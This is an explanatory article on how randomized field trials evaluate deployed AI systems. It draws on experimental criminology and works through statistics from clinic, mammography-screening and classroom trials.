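# Randomized field trials of deployed AI systems and the lessons of experimental criminology

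## What can a field trial show that a benchmark cannot?

A randomized field trial is an experiment in a real setting, such as a clinic, a school or a police district, in which researchers randomly choose which people or places get an intervention. The rest carry on without it as the control group, and researchers compare outcomes in the two groups. Drug makers test most new medicines this way, economists use the method on anti-poverty programs, and criminologists have applied it to bail, patrol and arrest. Researchers now also run such trials on AI systems that people use in their ordinary work.

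Most AI testing uses benchmarks rather than field trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or written patient cases. Testers score an AI system's output on these tasks but don't measure what happens to the people who use it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies. Nobody can test a system on every input it will receive, so testers use a sample of tasks, which is useful only to the extent that it predicts performance in practice.

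### Capability, use and benefit

Anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to know whether it can do the task, whether people use what it produces, and whether the people affected are better off. One does not guarantee the next. A model may write good advice that a busy nurse never opens, or that a nurse follows for a patient who would have recovered anyway. A benchmark score measures capability but not use or benefit, because no nurse or patient took part in producing it.

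*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the gap between what language models can do alone and what people achieve with them. The trial gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. It randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Given the full scenario and no human partner, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. The groups did not differ detectably in their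 choice of what to do.

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. Participants also often left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. A benchmark measures neither problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) focuses on the moment before the first message, when a real user has to work out which symptoms matter and how to describe them, a step that a benchmark case omits by giving the model a finished description.

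Bean's team tested two other kinds of benchmark, and neither predicted well how people did using the models. Scores on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios were largely uncorrelated with the human results, and in several cases a score above 80% accompanied human results below 20%. Simulated participants, played by a language model, did better than the real ones, and their results tracked the real ones only weakly. All three models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a user has left unsaid. The size of the gap between benchmark and human results is therefore a poor guide to current systems, but a higher exam score would not show whether the gap had closed.

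Nobody in that experiment was ill, so it provides no evidence about benefit. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a predictive model may forecast accurately even though acting on its forecasts improves nothing, since the result depends on how people and institutions respond. A hospital could predict perfectly which patients will miss their appointments and still have no useful way to act on the predictions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tries to bring effects on people into routine testing by letting clinicians, educators and other experts help define what the tests measure. That should produce better-chosen measures, but they still measure how a model behaves, and any effect on people's lives inferred from them is a guess until somebody checks it on people.

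### The outcome nobody sees

"Better off" means better off than without the system, and most of the difficulty is in making that comparison. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that evaluating a deployed model is closer to causal inference, or working out what causes what, than to the computational tests that machine-learning researchers normally run.

The standard definition of a causal effect compares two potential outcomes for the same person over the same period: Y(1), the outcome with the AI system, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes ever occurs. If a patient's doctor consulted an AI, researchers cannot observe what would have happened to that patient without it, so they cannot directly measure the effect on that patient. They instead estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean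 of Y(1) − Y(0) across everyone in the trial.

An invented benefits office has 2,000 applicants and an AI assistant that helps people fill in the claim form. The outcome is whether a claim is approved within 30 days. The table can show both potential outcomes, with and without the assistant, only because the example is made up.

| Applicants | Approved without the assistant | Approved if they use it | Share who use it when offered |
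|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at ease with forms | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| 1,000 who struggle with forms | 40% | 45% | 20% |

The assistant adds five points for anyone who uses it. Suppose the office offers it to everybody and then compares users with non-users. The users are 800 confident applicants and 200 struggling ones, and 77% of them win approval. Among the non-users the mix is reversed and the figure is 48%. The assistant appears to be worth 29 points. But these same users would have reached 72% with no assistant at all, so 24 of the 29 points come from who they are. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it has a general form:

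*users' result − non-users' result = effect on users + (users' result without the system − non-users' result without the system)*

An analyst can shrink the term in brackets by comparing people whose recorded traits are similar, but their unrecorded traits may still differ. *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023), a review of randomized trials in criminal justice, points out that "you can't control for motivation."

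Comparing the office with its own past fails for another reason. Suppose the office was short of staff last year and approved 52% of claims. It has since hired more people, and would have approved 60% this year without the assistant. With the assistant available, it approves 62.5%. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 10.5 points, but eight of those points come from the new staff. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, warns that AI use and better performance can occur together in an organization because keener staff adopted the tool, or because something else changed in the same months.

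If the office instead draws lots to offer the assistant to 1,000 applicants and keeps the other 1,000 as a control group, each group will contain about 500 confident applicants and 500 less confident ones, because the lottery is unrelated to confidence. It also roughly balances motivation, family help, and everything else that nobody recorded. The control group's average therefore estimates what the other group would have got without the offer, the Y(0) that nobody can observe, and the difference between the groups estimates the average effect of making the offer. These estimates also require that helping one applicant doesn't change another's result, as it might if assisted claims were processed first.

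### Reading the lottery

Before the draw, the office's researchers should name a primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the trial. Here it is approval within 30 days. Naming it in advance stops them from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well.

Half of those offered the assistant never open it. Intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in the group to which they were randomly assigned. Counted this way, 62.5% of the offered group win approval, against 60% of the control group, an effect of 2.5 points. Dropping the people who ignored the offer would be a mistake, because it would compare the users' 77% with the control group's 60% and reintroduce selection bias. The intention-to-treat figure also matches the decision the office faces, because the office can offer the assistant but cannot make anyone use it. If the offer does nothing for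 people who ignore it, dividing 2.5 points by 0.5, the share who used the assistant, gives the five-point effect for users.

A different random assignment would have given a slightly different estimate. A confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and the usual 95% interval here runs from about −1.8 to 6.8 points. So the office could not rule out that the assistant has no effect or even does mild harm, even though the example assumes that it works. The trial is too small. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists, is only about one in five for an effect of 2.5 points. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which would take roughly 6,000 applicants in each group. A result of "no significant difference" from the smaller trial would mean very little, though people often misread such results.

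### Criminology's head start

Experimental criminology uses experiments, mostly in the field, to test ways of preventing and responding to crime. Some date it to the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a randomized trial of a support program for boys in Massachusetts that ran from 1939 to 1945, according to *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, a follow-up 72 years later. Farrington, Lösel and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental criminology*, start the field's modern American history with a project in Manhattan in the early 1960s that compared money bail with release on a promise to return to court. In 1977 a National Academy of Sciences report urged the US Justice Department to use more large randomized trials, and many followed, including the Minneapolis experiment on arrest for domestic violence. Farrington and Welsh (2006), in *Half Century of Randomized Experiments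 on Crime and Justice*, described more than 100 randomized experiments. The field gained its own academy in 1998 and its own journal in 2005. Farrington's co-authors on the 2019 paper, all current or past presidents of the academy, decline to call the randomized trial a general gold standard, because many important topics cannot be studied with one.

An early experiment in Kansas City, Missouri, shows how a field study can change policy on weak evidence. In 1972 the city's police wanted to know whether routine patrol, officers driving around between calls, prevented crime. In *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment*, Kelling, Pate and colleagues (1974) describe matching 15 police beats into five sets of three by crime, income and similar features. In each set, police entered one beat only when somebody called, kept the usual single car in another, and put two to three times the usual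 patrol in the third. The experiment started in July but failed within a month because the division was short of officers and some officers broke the rules. It resumed in October and ran for a year.

The researchers made 648 statistical comparisons, covering crime, fear, attitudes to the police, response times and road accidents. Forty were significant, compared with about 32 expected by chance alone at the conventional 5% threshold. Kelling's team said there was overwhelming evidence that patrol made no difference within the range they had tested. The police chief went further, writing that routine patrol in marked cars "has little value in preventing crime or making citizens feel safe."

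Fifteen beats were too few to support that conclusion. Sherman and Weisburd (1992) pointed out in *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?* that a 300% rise in outdoor robberies in the beats with reduced patrol was not statistically significant, because it came to less than one extra robbery a month. No one independently measured how much patrol each beat received, and cars answering calls may have given the "no patrol" beats nearly the normal police presence. The random assignment is also in doubt. The 1974 report describes the division of beats as random, but the planners also avoided clustering the no-patrol beats, and Farrington's group classes the study as a quasi-experiment, one without proper random assignment. In *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the original crime data, comparing the extra-patrol beats with the control beats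 and grouping crimes more broadly to gain statistical power. They found modest effects of patrol on crime, though they call their findings "not unequivocal."

### What carries over to AI

Police officers have discretion, and some in Kansas City drove in areas where the plan did not allow it. Nurses, teachers and caseworkers have the same freedom with an AI system's advice, so a field trial tests the system together with how staff use it. Serious outcomes are also rare in both fields. In *The problem is not just sample size*, Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues examine how low crime rates in smaller cities reduce the statistical power of policing experiments. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a Kenyan trial of an AI assistant whose advice clinicians could ignore, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) recorded too few deaths and hospital admissions for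 a useful comparison.

A field trial may depend on records kept by the organization being evaluated. Police departments, for example, compile the crime counts by which the public judges them. Kelling's team thought those counts could be manipulated, consciously or not, and added a survey that asked residents and businesses whether they had been victims. Similarly, the developer or deployer of an AI system often holds its logs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that when outsiders cannot access a model, their chance of reproducing a study depends on such records.

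Policymakers also act on results before anyone has replicated them. In 1989 the mayor of Minneapolis opposed hiring more patrol officers because of the Kansas City experiment, which nobody had repeated. AI systems are often deployed before even one experiment has been done. Bean's team cites survey evidence that one in six American adults already consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, yet the team found no evidence that the models they tested helped people do better than they would with a search engine.

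The comparison is limited because a language model may change during a trial, while an arrest is the same intervention in the ninth month as in the first. If the developer updates the model partway through, an average over the whole period describes a mixture of systems.

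## How is a trial of a deployed AI system run and read?

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients, often with no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes. Each time an officer leaves a field such as diagnosis or medication, the model reads the record so far and returns a color. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the officer may open, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold until a yellow box drew her attention to his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and referred him to a specialist,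 who confirmed a heart defect.

One such case can't show whether patients in general do better. Two consecutive studies tested this with nearly the same tool in nearly the same clinics. The first found fewer errors in patients' records, but the second found no detectable benefit to the patients.

### Fewer errors in the records

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. From March 1 onward, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95%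 confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than officers without it.

The panel applied a strict standard. Korom's team calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for roughly every 14 visits, which implies that the raters found such an error in more than half of the visits without the tool. The raters also often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement doesn't favor either group, but it leaves some doubt about what counted as an error.

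The raters also could not see the patients. They judged care by its written record, a proxy outcome, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those it reached, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients had no outcome data.

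The 16% and 13% reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors also depended on a campaign to get officers to use the tool. Before the campaign, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. In the first month, officers with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group would have. Penda then coached officers individually, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters, took part in the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors.

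### Why the lottery picked clinicians

Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients on April 22, four days after the first study ended. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and each patient's group depended on which officer saw them. This is called cluster randomization because it randomly assigns whole groups, here all the patients of one officer, instead of individuals.

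Assigning individual patients would have made the analysis simpler, but the model's advice could have influenced the care of patients in the control group. An officer who had just read its advice on one child's ear infection would remember it when treating the next child, even if that child was in the control group. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, call this kind of contamination one of the most common reasons for randomizing clusters. They also warn that randomizing clusters creates a new risk. Staff who recruit patients after the draw and know which clinicians got the intervention may recruit different sorts of patients for each group. At Penda, patients agreed to take part before their consultation, and neither they nor the staff who phoned them afterwards knew which group they were in. The two groups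 had similar ages and diagnoses.

Hemming and Taljaard advise randomizing the smallest practical unit, because statistical power depends heavily on the number of units. The Penda trial randomized officers, which gave it 103 units instead of the 16 it would have had by randomizing whole clinics. As a result, officers from both groups worked in the same buildings and could talk. A software fault also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, affecting 45 encounters.

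The timing may have mattered more. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the control officers had been using AI Consult until a few days earlier. Korom's team had evidence that users learned from it. Over the first study, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the control group. Anything that control officers had learned would make the tool look less useful in the second study.

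### Whom the trial counted

Research assistants screened 17,626 patients, and the main analysis included just over half of them.

| Reason for leaving the analysis | Patients removed | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the entry criteria | 6,713 | 10,913 |
| Declined to take part | 322 | 10,591 |
| Saw an officer outside the trial, saw officers from both groups, or had no linked record | 889 | 9,702 |
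| Withdrew | 11 | 9,691 |
| Lost to follow-up | 90 | 9,601 |
| Saw several officers from the same group | 254 | 9,347 |

The entry criteria excluded planned wellness visits, emergencies and people whom the researchers could not contact later. Those exclusions narrow the range of patients to whom the result applies, but they don't bias the comparison. Exclusions after randomization need more care. Agweyu's team describe their analysis as intention-to-treat, but they left out 560 patients whom more than one participating officer had treated, because those patients didn't belong to a single cluster. They may have been unusual patients, perhaps because their visits were longer or more complicated. The trial recorded only 196 failures in total, so a few more in one arm would have shifted the result slightly.

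Follow-up was far better than in the first study. The researchers lost 90 patients to follow-up, fewer than 1% of the total, though 61 of the 90 were in the AI group.

The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors then judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group, and a third settled disagreements they could not resolve. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary the trial's nonprofit sponsor published the month before enrollment, and so before there were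 any results, gave the aim as fewer patients returning with unresolved problems or needing emergency care.

### Failures rose in the raw count and fell after adjustment

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Trials often compare such results using odds, the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. Dividing the AI group's odds by the control group's gives an odds ratio, which is below 1 when failures are less common with AI. The raw counts give an odds ratio of (102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560), or 1.08, so failures were slightly more common with AI. After adjustment, Agweyu's team reported an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which means the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI.

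The most likely explanation is how patients were spread across the clinics. The trial's statistician randomly assigned officers to the two groups in blocks of four, six or eight. This kept the groups about equal overall, but the split of patients was often uneven within individual clinics.

| Clinic | Control patients | AI patients |
|---|---|---|
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
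| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |

Failure rates can vary between clinics for reasons unrelated to AI. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* gives two reasons: clinics treat different patients, and the clinics themselves differ. If more of the AI group's patients happened to attend clinics where treatment often fails, the raw failure count would make the tool look worse than it is.

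An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 11 of 1,100 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined figures show a rise of a third because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, describe a real case in trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, where adding up the patients across trials reversed the drug's apparent effect on heart attacks. They checked 157 other sets of pooled trials and found nine reversals, none statistically significant.

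The remedy is to compare patients within the same clinic and then combine those comparisons. Agweyu's team did so with a regression model of this form, where *p* is a patient's chance of treatment failure and *AI* is 1 for patients in the AI group and 0 for the rest:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × AI + clinic effect + officer effect*

The clinic effect accounts for whatever makes failure more or less common at a given clinic. If one busy officer in the AI group has an unusually high number of failures, each of them weighs against the tool in the raw count, but the officer effect lets the model attribute them to that officer instead. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the adjusted odds ratio.

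The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since AI Consult did not affect which clinics had more difficult patients, but it is still fragile. There were only about 12 failures per clinic, and the paper's main tables give the number of patients by clinic but not the number of failures, so readers cannot use them to check whether clinic differences caused the reversal. Agweyu's team note that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool. This is weaker support than it seems, because their model pulls the estimate for any clinic with few failures toward the overall average, which was bound to make the clinics' estimates similar.

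Splitting the officers within each clinic, as Penda had done in the first study, might have avoided much of the problem. Hemming and Taljaard recommend considering this kind of restricted randomization, especially when there are few units. The balance would still not have been perfect, because officers at Penda move between clinics.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The family doctors also rated the records of 2,000 encounters. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These results agree with the first study's, though this study used a different panel and OpenAI took no part in the analysis. But officers could copy GPT-4o's suggestions into the record, so the doctors may have been rating some text that the model wrote.

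Officers' prescriptions changed much less. Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, 79% of the control group and 76% of the AI group got antibiotics. Antibiotic use was correct for 46% and 42% respectively. The groups did not detectably differ in incorrect malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons were small. The one on correct antibiotic use covered 315 patients, and its confidence interval ran from half to one and a half times the control group's odds, so it can't rule out a useful improvement or a real decline. In an analysis the researchers added later, antibiotic spending per patient was 15 US cents lower with AI, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

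The red alerts suggest one reason good advice did not have more effect, which is that officers often did not follow it fully. The panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases the panel thought the officer's choice was not justified. Since most of the advice was sound, the panel must often have been faulting officers for ignoring it or following only part of it.

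In the first study, Penda had coached clinical officers to use AI Consult. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, because its purpose was to measure the effect in routine care. Its result therefore applies to AI Consult as officers chose to use it. A clinic network that did more to encourage its staff to use the tool might get a larger benefit from the same model.

### How many patients would have been enough?

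Researchers choose a trial's size before it starts, by deciding what effect they want to be able to detect. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for the number of patients in each group. With a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, it is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

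Here *p₁* is the failure rate without the intervention and *p₂* the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a trial designed to detect an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many patients.

The formula assumes that each patient is a separate piece of evidence. Patients of the same officer are not quite that, since a careful officer's patients will tend to do well together. A cluster trial therefore multiplies *n* by the design effect:

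*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC*

The average officer sees *m* patients in the trial. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in outcomes that is between officers rather than among the same officer's patients. At an ICC of 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering does not reduce the trial's precision. At an ICC of 1, all of an officer's patients have the same outcome, so together they provide only as much information as one patient.

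Agweyu's team planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The sample-size formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. They expected 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. Multiplying by 1.5 and allowing for 10% loss to follow-up brings the total for both groups to about 7,700 patients. They set a target of 9,000.

Halving failures was an ambitious hope for a tool that officers could ignore. If the true effect equals the trial's own estimate, an odds ratio of 0.77, and 2.0% of control patients fail, the rate with AI would be about 1.54%. Detecting that fall takes about 12,900 patients per group before adjusting for clustering and 19,300 after, or nearly 39,000 in total. The trial had about a quarter as many, which gave it only about 30% power to detect such an effect.

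Running the Penda trial longer would not have solved this. As each officer sees more patients, the design effect grows and each new patient adds less information. With the ICC the researchers assumed, 52 officers could never provide as much information as 9,300 independent patients, however many people they treated. At 90 patients per officer, the trial would have needed about 215 officers per group, roughly four times as many as took part.

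NPR reports a much larger number from Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, who said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. NPR does not give the assumptions behind the figure, but in its article the number seems to refer to treatment failure. If so, the "meaningful difference" would be small, because 139,000 people are enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.8%, before adjusting for clustering.

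The trial paper points to a different outcome. In discussing hospitalization and death, it says that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients. PATH had hired two academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to work out how much larger the trial would have to be to add serious adverse events as another primary outcome. These events were rare, affecting 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group. With the control group's rate of 0.37% and a reduction of 23%, the formula gives about 143,000 people in total before accounting for clustering. That is close to Mateen's figure of 139,000, though Das and Watson may have used other inputs. The estimate of 39,000 probably doesn't conflict with Mateen's, because the two concern different outcomes.

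### What the result supports, and how others reported it

The trial did not detect a benefit to patients, but did not rule out a modest one. Its confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 excludes the halving of failures that the researchers planned to detect. In absolute terms, they put the plausible range between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A clinic manager could reasonably read that as mildly encouraging for a tool that costs 4 cents a patient. The researchers call the tool safe in the abstract, but they concede in the discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms.

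NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 converted to a percentage, and the article did not mention that the AI group actually had more failures. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, gave the raw rates of 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it but left out the adjusted result. The two accounts therefore leave opposite impressions of whether failures fell or rose, though both stated plainly that the trial had not shown better outcomes for patients.

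Coverage of the first study was less careful about what the researchers had measured. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) announced that a "study of 40,000 patient visits" had found fewer errors, and TIME described the 16% and 13% reductions as coming from 20,000 visits with the tool and a similar number without it. Physicians had rated only 5,666 visits, about one in seven. The larger number makes the finding seem more precise than it was, and neither percentage measured whether patients got better.

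## What have trials found in screening, schools, offices and courts?

At Penda's clinics in Kenya, AI advice improved what clinicians wrote in the record, but its effect on patients remained uncertain. Researchers have also run trials of deployed AI systems in breast screening, schools, offices and a county court. Some of these trials were much larger than Penda's, and some tested people after they no longer had access to the AI.

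### Breast screening

In European screening programs, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested a method that requires fewer readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

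| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial's primary outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are often more aggressive or advanced than cancers found at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was higher in the AI group, and that difference was statistically significant.

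Interval cancers are nevertheless the more informative outcome, because sensitivity can rise without any woman being better off. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its 338 cancers detected at screening would still have given a sensitivity of 78.4%. Most of the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only about two points come from fewer interval cancers.

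Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers than those without it, but only 11 fewer appeared later in their group. Since random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

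The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that it didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, rather than whether it lowered the rate. Researchers use non-inferiority tests when a new method has some other advantage, and here the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. To pass, the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate 1.2 times that of the control group, or about 2.1 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because that whole range is below 1.2, but the range includes 1, so the trial didn't show an improvement.

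Passing such a test is stronger evidence than a finding of "no significant difference." If a trial a quarter of the size had produced the same ratio, its confidence interval would have run from about 0.48 to 1.60. The difference would still not have been significant, but the trial could not have ruled out a 60% rise in interval cancers. Passing also depends on the choice of margin, and the Swedish trial would have failed with a margin of 15%.

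A large fall in interval cancers was never likely. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of them on the previous mammogram. On that basis, even a perfect reader would have prevented only about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the control group. A 12% reduction, if real, would be a useful part of that. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a plausible range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

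ecancer's headline goes further than these data allow. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and the control group had 59, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would still arise about one time in nine.

The trial's main practical result is that a screening program could cut its reading work by nearly half without a large increase in missed cancers. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, calls for repeating the randomized trial in a second health system.

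Earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy did not measure outcomes beyond detection. Software that highlights possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the share rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, with most of the gain in small adenomas. Neither that trial nor a similar one with 1,058 patients measured whether fewer people later developed or died of bowel cancer.

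### Schools

Education has more of these experiments than it did a year ago. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI as of November 2026, up from 20 in March.

An influential early trial took place in a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly a thousand students into three groups for four 90-minute math sessions. After the teacher's lecture, all the students practiced the same kinds of problems. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and instructed to offer hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without notes or a computer.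 Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

During practice, GPT Base users scored 48% higher than the control group and GPT Tutor users 127% higher. On the exam, GPT Base users scored 17% lower than the control group, while GPT Tutor users did about as well. The practice scores measured what students could do with the model, so they were a poor guide to what students had learned. The students also misjudged their own learning. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, GPT Base users thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better.

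Most GPT Base users asked for the answer, and the model got it right only 51% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in high school math, which would probably raise practice scores further, but a student who copies a correct answer still hasn't practiced. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial does not show whether the loss lasted.

### Helping the tutor instead of the student

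When a student makes a mistake in an online math session, a human tutor using Tutor CoPilot can press a button and get suggested replies to edit and send. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the tool with FEV Tutor, a tutoring company, and a school district in the southern United States (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024). The company randomly assigned 900 tutors to get the tool or to work as usual. Between late March and mid-May 2024, 783 of them taught the study's 1,013 students, who were in grades 3 to 6.

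Students passed the short end-of-lesson quiz in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with other tutors. The gain was nine percentage points among students of the lowest-rated tutors. For sessions in which a tutor used the tool, the researchers estimate a gain of 14 points, which implies that tutors who had it used it in roughly three sessions out of ten. Tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

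The researchers had planned to judge the trial by the end-of-year math test, not the quiz. But students changed tutors so often that most had some tutors with the tool and some without, so the researchers focused on results from single sessions. They found no significant improvement in year-end test scores, students' ratings of their tutors, or students' ratings of their own confidence in math.

The quiz result is still useful, because students had to pass to move on to the next lesson. Its precision is less certain, because the trial randomly assigned tutors but the main analysis doesn't account for similarity among all of a tutor's sessions, just among those with the same student. Wang and colleagues report that the result held up in other versions of the analysis.

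### AI tutors over months and years

More recent trials have followed students for longer, with mixed results. Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile.

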